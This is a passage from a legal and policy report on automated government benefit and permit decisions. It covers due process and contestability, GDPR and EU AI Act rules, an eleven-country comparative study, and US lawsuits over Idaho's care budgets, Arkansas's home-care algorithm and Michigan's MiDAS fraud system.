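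Evaluation alone does little for a person whom the agency has wrongly refused. Suppose 4 percent of 10,000 files end in a wrong denial and the agency checks a random 500. It will find and can correct about 20 wrong denials, but about 380 more people will remain without their money, and neither they nor the agency will know which of the remaining denials were wrong. If one faulty rule caused the errors, the agency can correct it, run every file again and pay what it owes, but if a model misreads unusual letters in unpredictable ways, somebody has to reread the files.

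Even when a tool reduces errors on average, people still need a way to challenge decisions made with it. Ho and colleagues suggest that if staff make errors in 15 percent of cases with an AI fraud tool and 25 percent without it, the agency can regard the tool as the better method. It probably is, but some people in the 15 percent would have received the right decision from unaided staff.

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, objects to judging procedure by its error rate at all. He argues that, except in trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their case, receive an explained judgment from a human being, and appeal. He borrows Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea that whoever judges should be someone who could one day be judged in the same way, which they think valuable even if it does not improve accuracy. He imagines a state offering disability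 claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. On his view, courts should refuse to enforce the bargain even if claimants would be better off on average.

Pasquale acknowledges that he knows of no highest court that has decided whether due process requires a human judge. His position has a practical weakness, because an official who signs whatever the software recommends meets the requirement only formally. Ho and colleagues criticize human review that comes only at the final stage for this reason, and would rather involve staff in designing and testing the system. But someone whose benefits have stopped may still want to talk to a person with the power to restore them, and an official does not gain that power by helping to design or test the system.

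### Building in the means to challenge a decision

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations based on a workshop with government officials, technology companies and advocates. It recommends that agencies plan for contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, before they choose any software. Agencies should tell people that software played a part in their case and what they would have to show to change the result. They should also keep old versions of the system and thorough records so that they can reproduce the decision during an appeal. This matters particularly for language models, which can give different answers to the same file.

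They also want claimants to be able to raise considerations that the software ignored. If the legal test for a treatment is "medical necessity" and the program considers five factors, a claimant must be free to rely on a sixth. They would apply the same standards to software that only advises, because the official who formally makes the decision may have no discretion. A loan officer, for example, may be required to reject every applicant who scores below a fixed cut-off.

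Agencies have to write much of this into the contract. If an agency buys a system without securing access to its records and logic, the supplier may call them trade secrets when a claimant appeals. Landau and colleagues therefore want tenders to require contestability as a core feature and to bar contractors from using intellectual property claims to obstruct a challenge. Ho and colleagues, who also favour acting through procurement, would have suppliers compete in small trials against existing staff and would require data in formats that let an agency change supplier. Both proposals depend on officials who know what to ask for, and a small town buying permit software may not have any.

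An explanation alone may not satisfy due process. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that a person who learns that her score was 0.73 still cannot check it. He proposes a right to rerun the system with changed inputs, so that a claimant could see, for example, whether correcting one wage entry reverses the refusal. This suits a rule engine well, but with a fraud score it could help dishonest claimants find the cut-off. For high-risk uses, he would allow access only through licensed representatives.

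Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms, most of them outside government benefits. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 when they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of 11 when they obtained none. He says selection effects almost certainly explain the association. His coding adds to these effects, because he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so.

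A hearing with good records can correct one file, but the software may still repeat the error in thousands of others. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 5,000 people, 5 percent of them appeal, and all who appeal win. The agency pays 250 people, and the other 4,750 get nothing. The appeals reveal the fault if someone looks for a pattern, which is why Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number and subject of challenges. Random checks are still necessary, because the people who appeal may have different problems from those who give up. Once a faulty rule is found, the agency needs to find everyone the rule affected and reopen their cases. Neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* obliges it to do so, and a claimant who never appealed may need a statute or a class action to get her money.

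## Statutes, and how eleven legal systems would treat the same refusal

Some legislatures have tried to fill gaps in constitutional due process with rules written for automated decisions. The rules differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply when no human takes part in a decision, and others apply when the software is used for a purpose listed in the law.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a benefit has such effects. The regulation makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the automation and provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception, so a government that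 wants software to refuse claims without human involvement generally has to legislate first. Article 22 covers rule engines as well as trained models. Only natural persons can invoke it, so a company applying for a building permit cannot.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official sign each result. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because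 the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

The same reasoning seems to cover a benefits office that refuses claims whenever a score is high. It less clearly covers a score used only to choose which files to investigate, because an investigation may not affect a person as seriously as a refusal, unless payments stop in the meantime.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on how much such a person can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court interpreted this as a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be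 enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what she may see. Both cases were about private credit, but public authorities are subject to the same articles.

### National rules in Germany, Britain and the United States

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions, but only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a vague condition is met. Social benefits have their own code, and section 31a of its tenth book allows fully automated benefit decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the case individually. It does not mention discretion.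 German law therefore sets stricter conditions for automating a decision on a kiosk licence than for automating one on a benefit.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. It has to tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and give her access to a human if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters to disability claimants, but a law can authorise those decisions too.

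The Department for Work and Pensions has had a power of this kind for much longer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. The section does not require anyone to look at the claim. The 1998 Act gives councils no such power over planning applications.

The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions. The nearest equivalent is the White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025, which created the "high-impact" label. It requires testing, monitoring, trained human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. Because the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, a claimant normally cannot sue to enforce it. It also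 does not bind the state offices that decide unemployment claims or the cities that issue building permits.

### Benefits on the EU's high-risk list

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by purpose in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an income-averaging program like Robodebt would probably fall outside both the Act and the American inventory.

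The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives two examples of high-risk systems under the entry. One recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. The other assesses the eligibility of applications for income support and ranks them by priority, and the Commission counts it as high-risk partly because the ranking affects when people are paid. American agencies can argue that a tool that reorders a queue is not the "principal basis" for any decision, but that argument would not help a European agency whose tool also assesses eligibility.

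Some tools are exempt because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. A chatbot that gives the case handler an applicant's age is exempt, whereas one that answers legal questions about her eligibility is high-risk. The Commission also exempts software that summarises medical reports, assuming that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That assumption is fragile because agencies buy such software largely so that their staff can read less.

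The developer of a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The authority using the system must assign oversight to competent people and tell claimants that the system is involved in decisions about them. Before first using it, a public authority must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be harmed, how staff will oversee it and where people can complain.

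Article 86 gives a person harmed by the decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an official makes the decision with the software's help.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, partly because the technical standards developers need were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless someone significantly changes the design first. A claimant scored by a system already in service may therefore wait more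 than three years for these protections.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 because it lies outside the postponed chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a system high-risk has also been postponed. Until December 2027, an authority could reasonably refuse a request for an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR may oblige it to give one.

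### Permits and licences off the list

Annex III covers software for examining visa and residence permit applications, but it has no entry for trading licences, zoning or building permits. The amending regulation's preamble supports the view that these are outside the list, because it mentions tools that score people's applications for permits and licences as an example of bias in AI systems other than high-risk ones. A preamble does not bind courts, but it is good evidence of what the legislators thought. The Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and found no need for immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

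A single project can fall on both sides of the boundary. Suppose a wheelchair user wants a ramp at her front door and applies for a grant to pay for it and a permit to build it. AI that reviews the grant application would probably be high-risk, because it decides on public assistance. The same company's AI could review the permit application without an impact assessment or an explanation under Article 86. She would still have her rights under the GDPR and national administrative law.

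The usual justification is that losing a benefit threatens a person's livelihood, while a refused permit seldom does. This is reasonable for house extensions but weaker for trading licences, because a trader who loses her licence may lose her whole income.

The 2026 amendments changed one thing for permits by allowing the developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. An authority needs to know applicants' ethnicity, health or other sensitive characteristics to test for bias, but the GDPR normally stops it from processing such data. The amendments do not require this processing, so a city can still leave its permit software untested for bias.

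### One questionnaire for eleven legal systems

Statutes are hard to compare because each uses its own categories. A research team based at three Italian universities therefore gave experts from different legal systems the same invented cases and asked how their own law would resolve them. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, describes the method, which comparative lawyers developed in the 1990s to look for common ground in European private law. Because experts have to start from the facts, the method can show that two countries with very different statutes give the applicant the same remedy, or that two countries with the same principle apply it differently.

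The questionnaire had six general questions and seven cases. At a workshop in Rome in April 2024, the experts replaced one case, added another, and adjusted all of them until each could in theory arise in every legal system. The eleven systems are Austria, China, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's own administration. The experts finished their answers at the end of 2024, and those for Italy and the United States were updated in October 2025. The results appeared in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* in 2026. Two of the invented applicants, the restaurant owner refused a pandemic bonus and Ms Tramp with her kiosk, are mentioned earlier in this report.

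### The refused bonus

The restaurant owner had applied for €5,000 and received only a message on a web page that she was not eligible. In *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a different expert or pair of experts answers for each country, and they first had to settle whether the message counted as a decision. In Austria it does, so she can appeal, and the court must establish the facts itself and decide whether she should receive the money. In Germany this is open to dispute, because people can appeal only against a binding decision, and the message might only inform her of her position without settling it. An authority that communicates through web pages can thus leave someone unsure whether she has a decision to challenge.

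Under French law, a decision based on an algorithm must carry a notice saying so, and since July 2020 a decision without the notice has been void. This remedy is unusually simple because she would win without proving anything about the software, although the authority could then refuse her again with the notice attached. French authorities must also be able to explain in detail how the processing worked in her case, so if nobody can explain a model, they may use it only to support a human decision.

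The expert on the EU's own administration concluded that the refusal was unlawful, because no EU law authorised full automation and the owner had not consented to it. The authority had also given no reasons and denied her a hearing. He noted that the Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about security surveillance, that a person must re-examine the result of an automated analysis before the authorities take an adverse measure against anyone. If the bonus had precise conditions, as seems likely, the software was probably a rule engine. A court could then identify the condition she had supposedly failed, check it, and possibly order the payment.

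The Estonian expert found the story improbable because public online services in Estonia must let people resume or restart an interrupted application, and may be liable if they do not. This requirement would probably have prevented the dispute.

### The refused kiosk licence

In *Case 2* of Zußner and Wang (2026), an authority refused Ms Tramp's licence as "contrary to the public interest", without saying more, after an AI program gave a negative opinion. The experts mostly agree that this is not an adequate statement of reasons. A comparable Chinese dispute from 2021 concerned a licence to sell liquefied petroleum gas. The city's building bureau had stressed that the gas was dangerous, but the provincial court found that the bureau had submitted no evidence that the application failed any legal condition. Wang concludes that the authority would have to show Ms Tramp which lawful standard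 she had not met, and that the law allows every factor the AI considered.

The experts agree much less on whether she can see the program's source code and whether the authority can give its reasons for the first time in court.

| Legal system | Access to the source code | Reasons first given in court |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Only if it is in the case file | Do not cure the defect, but the court decides the application itself |
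| China | Yes, unless it is a state or trade secret | Inadmissible if no human took part in the refusal |
| Estonia | Probably published online already | No case so far |
| EU administration | Unsettled; a court could at least order an explanation | Probably rejected |
| France | Yes | No direct answer |
| Germany | Probably neither necessary nor sufficient | Only the considerations that really led to the refusal |
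| Italy | Yes, even if the developer objects | Allowed as explanation, but a court may still annul |
| Netherlands | Not automatically; she must make a timely, specific request | Allowed; the court annuls but can leave the refusal in effect |
| Spain | Courts had refused it in a similar case by 2024 | No direct answer |
| United Kingdom | A court could order it but would be very reluctant | Normally only to clarify earlier reasons |
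| United States | Unlikely, especially if a company wrote the program | Not allowed |

Italy's position comes largely from disputes over teachers' jobs. A 2015 law set up a large recruitment plan in which an algorithm was supposed to match teachers to schools based on their rankings and preferences. Some highly ranked teachers received posts very far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. In two rulings in 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may use algorithms and encouraged an open mind about them. But it annulled the assignments because the authority had not published the program's criteria and nobody had meaningfully supervised the program during or after the process, as Ferrari Zumbini recounts.

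In another 2019 ruling, the Council of State held that a developer cannot rely on commercial confidentiality, because a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require. A regional court had ruled in 2017 that a description of the algorithm could not replace the code. A 2025 law requires Italian authorities to make sure that people know how the AI works and that its use can be traced.

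The experts who doubt the value of code have a reasonable case. Few applicants could read it, and the German experts argue that for a model trained on large amounts of data, even a specialist might not learn from it why the authority refused this kiosk. They would require the authority to explain the underlying logic and the deciding factors, which is close to what the Court of Justice required a few months later in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. For a rule engine, though, code can reveal errors that an explanation may hide. An authority's description reflects what its staff believe the program does, so if a programmer has entered a rule wrongly, the description will probably be wrong too.

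In Spain, the foundation Civio wanted to check Bosco, software that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, and asked for its code. Spain's transparency council gave Civio technical documents and test results but withheld the code, citing intellectual property. Two courts upheld the refusal. The second, in April 2024, also accepted that publishing the code would make the system easier to attack, and reasoned that people could still challenge each decision under ordinary law. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned these rulings and ordered the ministry to give Civio the code. The second court's point about individual challenges was weak, because such challenges do little to expose a rule that wrongly refuses people who never appeal.

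American law is likely to be least generous if a private company wrote the program, and many public bodies buy their software from such companies. The experts rely on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that let a company keep its sentencing software secret. That was a criminal case, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to a licence. In Britain the company might have to join the proceedings, and a judge might hear part of the case in private without Ms Tramp.

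The EU's courts would probably reject reasons that an authority gave only during the case, because people need the reasons to decide whether to sue. When software is involved, an official can also write a plausible justification afterwards without knowing what produced the negative opinion. The German experts would therefore allow the authority to present only its real considerations and require it to investigate why the algorithm reached its result. If the program is too opaque for that, the court would order the authority to decide again without using the program.

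Winning on this point may not get Ms Tramp a kiosk. A Dutch court can give the authority time to repair its reasoning, then annul the original refusal but leave its effects in place. Elsewhere the authority can often decide again and refuse her with better reasons. An Austrian court can do more for her because it considers her application itself, and a German court can order the licence if no other lawful outcome is possible.

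### How well the answers predict practice

These are predictions by one or two scholars for each legal system. Several of the scholars say no court has faced the question, including the Estonian expert on AI decisions without human reasoning and the German experts on whether code counts as reasons. Courts had handled related disputes over forestry notifications in Estonia and nitrogen permits in the Netherlands. The Spanish answer was accurate when written, but a Supreme Court ruling made it out of date within a year.

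The experts did not all classify the refusal in the same way, although they were given identical facts. The expert on the EU's administration treated Ms Tramp's refusal as a human decision that relied heavily on software. The German experts treated it as fully automated, and so found it unlawful under section 35a before considering any reasons. If a German court decided that the official's signature made it a human decision, the section 35a ban would not apply, and she would have to argue about reasons as in most other countries. The sharpest difference between the German answer and the rest may therefore come as much from how the experts understood the facts as from the law.

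The answers also describe what would happen if an applicant went to court and the authority followed the law. A Spanish decree requires authorities to publish a description of their automated systems, including their training data, but the Spanish expert reports that they do not do so proactively. A questionnaire for legal scholars cannot show how often refusals like Ms Tramp's occur, how many applicants give up, or whether officials really consider the software's advice.

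### A distorted fraud algorithm and two readings of the AI Act

Another of the seven cases concerns a welfare fraud detection algorithm that gives distorted results. This is harder to challenge than a refusal because the claimant may not have received a decision. The German ban covers issuing decisions, not software that only picks files for investigation, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to selection only if it affects people seriously enough. Someone may therefore have to challenge the system itself, as campaigners did successfully in the Netherlands in 2020. To prove distortion, they would need error rates for different groups. An authority may now collect sensitive data to calculate these rates but does not have to.

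The published study contains two readings of the AI Act that do not fit its text and would change the outcome of such cases. The first is that the Act forbids full automation. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and can override its output, but it does not require a person to approve every result. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that "generates a decision" on an applicant's eligibility for social benefits, which would make no sense if the Act prohibited such systems. An agency could arguably comply by having trained staff monitor thousands of automated decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Where full automation is unlawful,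 the reason is Article 22 of the GDPR or national law.

The high-risk list's exception for AI that detects financial fraud belongs to point 5(b), on credit scores. Point 5(a), on public benefits, has no equivalent. This counts against the other reading, that the exception takes public bodies' systems off the list. The Commission gives the example of AI that searches applications for sickness benefit and similar payments for signs of fraud and flags some for a case handler to investigate. It classifies this as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Commission's examples are not binding, but a court that disagreed would have to read into point 5(a) an exception that the legislators wrote only into point 5(b).

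The mistaken reading is closer to correct for taxes. Point 5(a) does not cover tax assessments, and according to the AI Act's preamble, systems designed for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law-enforcement tools. The AI Act could therefore protect a self-employed parent when an algorithm flags her benefit claim but not when a similar one flags her tax return, even if both use the same income records.

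## Court cases over automated benefit decisions

Claimants who have sued over benefit software have relied mainly on older law, especially the right to due process, the rules agencies must follow when making regulations, and the right to privacy. Newer statutes on automated decisions have given them little help.

Gules-Guctas (2025), in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 American court dockets concerning algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food benefits. The decisions departed from the law when agencies translated statutory requirements into computation, which Gules-Guctas attributes to flawed data, bad design choices and the inherent limits of the systems. Idaho fitted a budget formula to unreliable records. Michigan chose to treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud, and its software could not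 have judged from any set of multiple-choice questions whether someone meant to deceive the agency.

Court cases show how these systems fail, but not how often. A case reaches court only if the claimant suspects that something is wrong with the decision, finds a lawyer and has lost enough to make a suit worthwhile. Legal aid lawyers have little time, so they have reason to prefer challenging a sudden cut that hits thousands of people in the same way over a single odd refusal. Cuts to existing benefits are therefore probably over-represented, and delays and first-time refusals under-represented. Many suits also settle before a court has tested the claimants' account of what the software did.

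### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, also pays for help that lets disabled people live at home instead of in an institution. In Idaho, each adult with a developmental disability in this programme gets a yearly budget, which a formula calculates from an assessor's record of the person's needs. In 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell sharply. When participants asked why, officials told them the formula was a trade secret.

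The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012, in a case called *K.W. v. Armstrong* that grew to cover about 4,000 people. In the ACLU's first win, a federal judge barred the state from cutting people's budgets based on letters that gave the new amount but not the reason for the cut. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015. The state also had to hand over the formula, which the claimants' experts could then examine.

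In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula itself was so unreliable that using it violated due process. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, said in an interview the following year that the state had built the formula from records of past cases but had to throw out about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. He said the state's own tests had found differences between parts of the state that nobody could explain, and the claimants' experts had found statistical mistakes in the formula's structure.

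A better letter would not have fixed these faults, so the 2016 ruling is more important than the earlier one. The judge still allowed Idaho to set budgets by formula, but he required better data and regular testing. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new model. Even with cleaner records, a formula that predicts future needs from past spending will give too little to people whose needs the state used to neglect.

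### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled and elderly people to get out of bed, wash and eat. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours to approve. After that, an algorithm used the nurse's answers to a long questionnaire to put each person in one of a fixed set of categories, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a review of such lawsuits, quotes another recipient, Bradley Ledgerwood, as saying that losing his hours "would destroy my life".

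The state had a reasonable argument for the change, since nurses could give different hours to people with similar needs, while the algorithm gave the same hours for the same answers. But people with the same answers can have different needs. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot was missing. The litigation also revealed that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and that miscoding of cerebral palsy had changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly reducing them. Nurses could not correct these programming errors because they no longer set the hours.

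In a separate suit in 2016, a federal judge criticised the agency's letters. Ledgerwood and others then sued in state court and won on a different ground, that the public notice for the rule had not mentioned that a new method would set people's hours. Arkansas agencies, like federal ones, must consult the public on proposed rules. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and a trial judge declared the rule invalid in 2018. The agency tried to bring the method back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked.

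The ruling did not depend on whether the algorithm gave people the right number of hours, so the state remained free to adopt another one by the proper procedure. According to the claimants' lawyers in *Victories Against AI*, the state did so, and the replacement caused devastating cuts for a new group of disabled and elderly people. Another lawsuit overcame the state officials' claim to immunity and led to a settlement of $500,000 and promised improvements for more than 11,000 people. This is the winning side's account, but the sequence of events is clear enough to show that the first victory did not protect people from the next algorithm.

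### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. In suspected fraud cases, MiDAS applied a set of rules, issued the decision and began collecting the money. The dissenting opinion in a 2023 appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* (available on FindLaw), describes the system most fully.

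An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim or the software detected a conflict between benefits and wages. The wage records were quarterly, so MiDAS divided each total by 13 weeks. The judge gives the hypothetical example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 for every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper. Australia's Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging income over fortnights.

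MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the recipient had intentionally given false information, but a "no" made practically no difference. The result depended on the next question, which asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| She needed the money; someone else certified for her; someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
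| She had not yet been paid when she reported; she reported net pay instead of gross; she did not understand how to report; she thought her employer had reported for her | Overpayment by mistake, which she must repay |
| Other | The claim left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

The system treated a claimant's honest answer that she had needed the money as an admission of fraud. PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* faults the system for not distinguishing fraud from innocent mistakes. It did have a category for mistakes, but it assigned people to that category based on their choice from a list of answers that did not fit the question.

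The most harmful rule was probably the one that treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The US Department of Labor, which supervises state unemployment programmes, found that most of the automatic fraud findings arose this way. Because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, many letters went to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits, often at old addresses. Thousands came back undelivered, and nobody followed them up. The letters announcing a fraud finding gave a telephone number, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 percent of calls to it unanswered.

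A person found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1 percent a month on the total. If MiDAS classed $400 of benefits as fraudulent four years after payment, the bill was $400 + $1,600 + $1,232 = $3,232. The state collected the money by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo learned that she owed $34,475 from her credit report, while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

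People who appealed had trouble finding out what they were accused of, because neither MiDAS nor paper copies of its material were available at the hearing. The agency later sent the judges its reasons privately, and it removed judges who objected from the fraud appeals. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes missing records as a general problem in automated benefits.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

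The most commonly quoted figure comes from a state review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings, which concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. That is a precision of 7 percent, or about 1,600 correct findings and 20,900 false positives. The dissenting judge notes that others have since questioned the number. State evidence showed that MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings, and the claimants argued that at least half of those were wrong. The agency says that computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

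These figures differ partly because they count different things. Staff were involved in some of the 67,740 cases, one person can receive several findings, and a person who did not commit fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. At least half of the findings were probably wrong, and those made by software alone were the worst. Even a 50 percent error rate would be indefensible for a system that went on to seize people's wages without anyone looking at the file.

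Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, while the Department of Labor was looking into them. That November, the department found that the agency's practices broke federal law in six ways. No court had ordered the agency to stop, and the lawsuits mostly decided who would pay for the decisions it had already made.

### Agency, official or contractor

American states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court, but section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue individuals there for violating constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. The people accused through MiDAS therefore brought separate cases. Bauserman and others sued the agency in Michigan's courts in 2015, and Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors in federal court in 2017.

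The Bauserman plaintiffs had more success. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the suit was filed in time, but only for people whose money the state had taken recently enough. In 2022 it allowed them to seek damages from the state for violating the Michigan constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, which the legislature had already set aside. A judge gave final approval in January 2024 (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

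WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 of the 9,989 people who contacted the lawyers qualified for the settlement. They got back all of the $5.16 million they had lost, an average of about $1,600 each. They also split $3 million equally, about $940 each, and some received more for hardship. The judge called this a full settlement "or better" for everyone the lawyers could represent. But the 3,206 were only about 8 percent of the 40,000 people the agency says it wrongly accused. Some of the others had already received refunds after the agency reviewed its own files, and many had never paid anything. People who had spent months fighting a false accusation but had kept their money received nothing from the settlement.

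The claim against officials failed because of qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless existing law had clearly established the right they violated. In 2019 the federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case, because cutting off someone's benefits without warning or a hearing plainly violates *Goldberg*, whether a computer or a person does it. But the four plaintiffs who remained by 2023 had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them, and the state did not take their money until months or years later. The majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* held that no earlier case had clearly required more than the letters and appeals available in the meantime. The judges called MiDAS hard to defend as policy and thought that a computer should not decide whether someone intended to commit fraud, but they would have ruled the same way if human staff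 had made the decisions.

The dissenting judge argued that the plaintiffs lost their rights when MiDAS found them guilty, so the questionnaire was their only chance to defend themselves beforehand. This view seems more realistic, because an appeal that expires after 30 days is of little use to someone who has not yet heard of the accusation. The majority replied that nobody had linked the two remaining officials to the way the agency delivered its letters, which shows how hard it is to hold individuals responsible for a system that many people designed.

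Federal law also made it hard to sue as a group. One of the main complaints was that the letters had failed to reach people, but the trial judge refused to allow a class action because the court would have had to establish, person by person, who had received them.

The claims against the companies got further. FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions managed the project. Both argued that section 1983 did not apply to them because they were private firms and the agency had written the rules. In January 2022 the trial judge rejected that argument (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022)). A company does not act as the state merely because it depends on public contracts, but these firms' employees worked alongside officials, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager,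 and FAST had agreed to produce the templates for the questionnaires and notices.

FAST also argued that it had caused no harm, because the agency had treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before FAST arrived and the plaintiffs said they had never received the forms. The judge left this question to a jury. Records showed that someone had logged in to the plaintiffs' online accounts around the time the notices appeared there, including 22 times to Cahoo's account.

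The companies settled in January 2024, before a jury could decide the case (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The case therefore establishes that vendors can be sued for violating due process, but not that these vendors were liable. The judge's reasoning also gives companies a reason to avoid working with agency staff, since a firm that only sold a finished product would be harder to sue in this way, even if its software made the same mistakes.

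Another approach is to complain to a consumer protection agency, which avoids the constitutional question. In January 2024 the non-profit Upturn and its partners complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Deloitte's software for deciding Medicaid eligibility in Texas (Upturn, 2024). They argue that Deloitte had known for several years of similar errors in other states and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The commission can act against a company without showing that it acted jointly with the state. But individuals cannot sue under the statute the commission enforces, so a claimant who lost her insurance would depend on the commission to act.

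### Why claims about notice succeed

In these three states, arguments about missing or inadequate notice won most often. A judge doesn't need to understand software to see that a letter gives no reason, and *Goldberg* and later cases provide plenty of precedent. The remedy is also modest, since the agency only has to explain its decision before it cuts a payment.

Claimants' victories in these cases are narrow, so they seldom decide whether an agency may use an algorithm. The agency can rewrite a letter that a court found inadequate, or republish an improperly adopted rule and invite comments. Settlements decide even less, because they bind only the parties. The Idaho case came closest to a ruling on the software itself, but the claimants needed the formula, experts to analyse it and four years of litigation.

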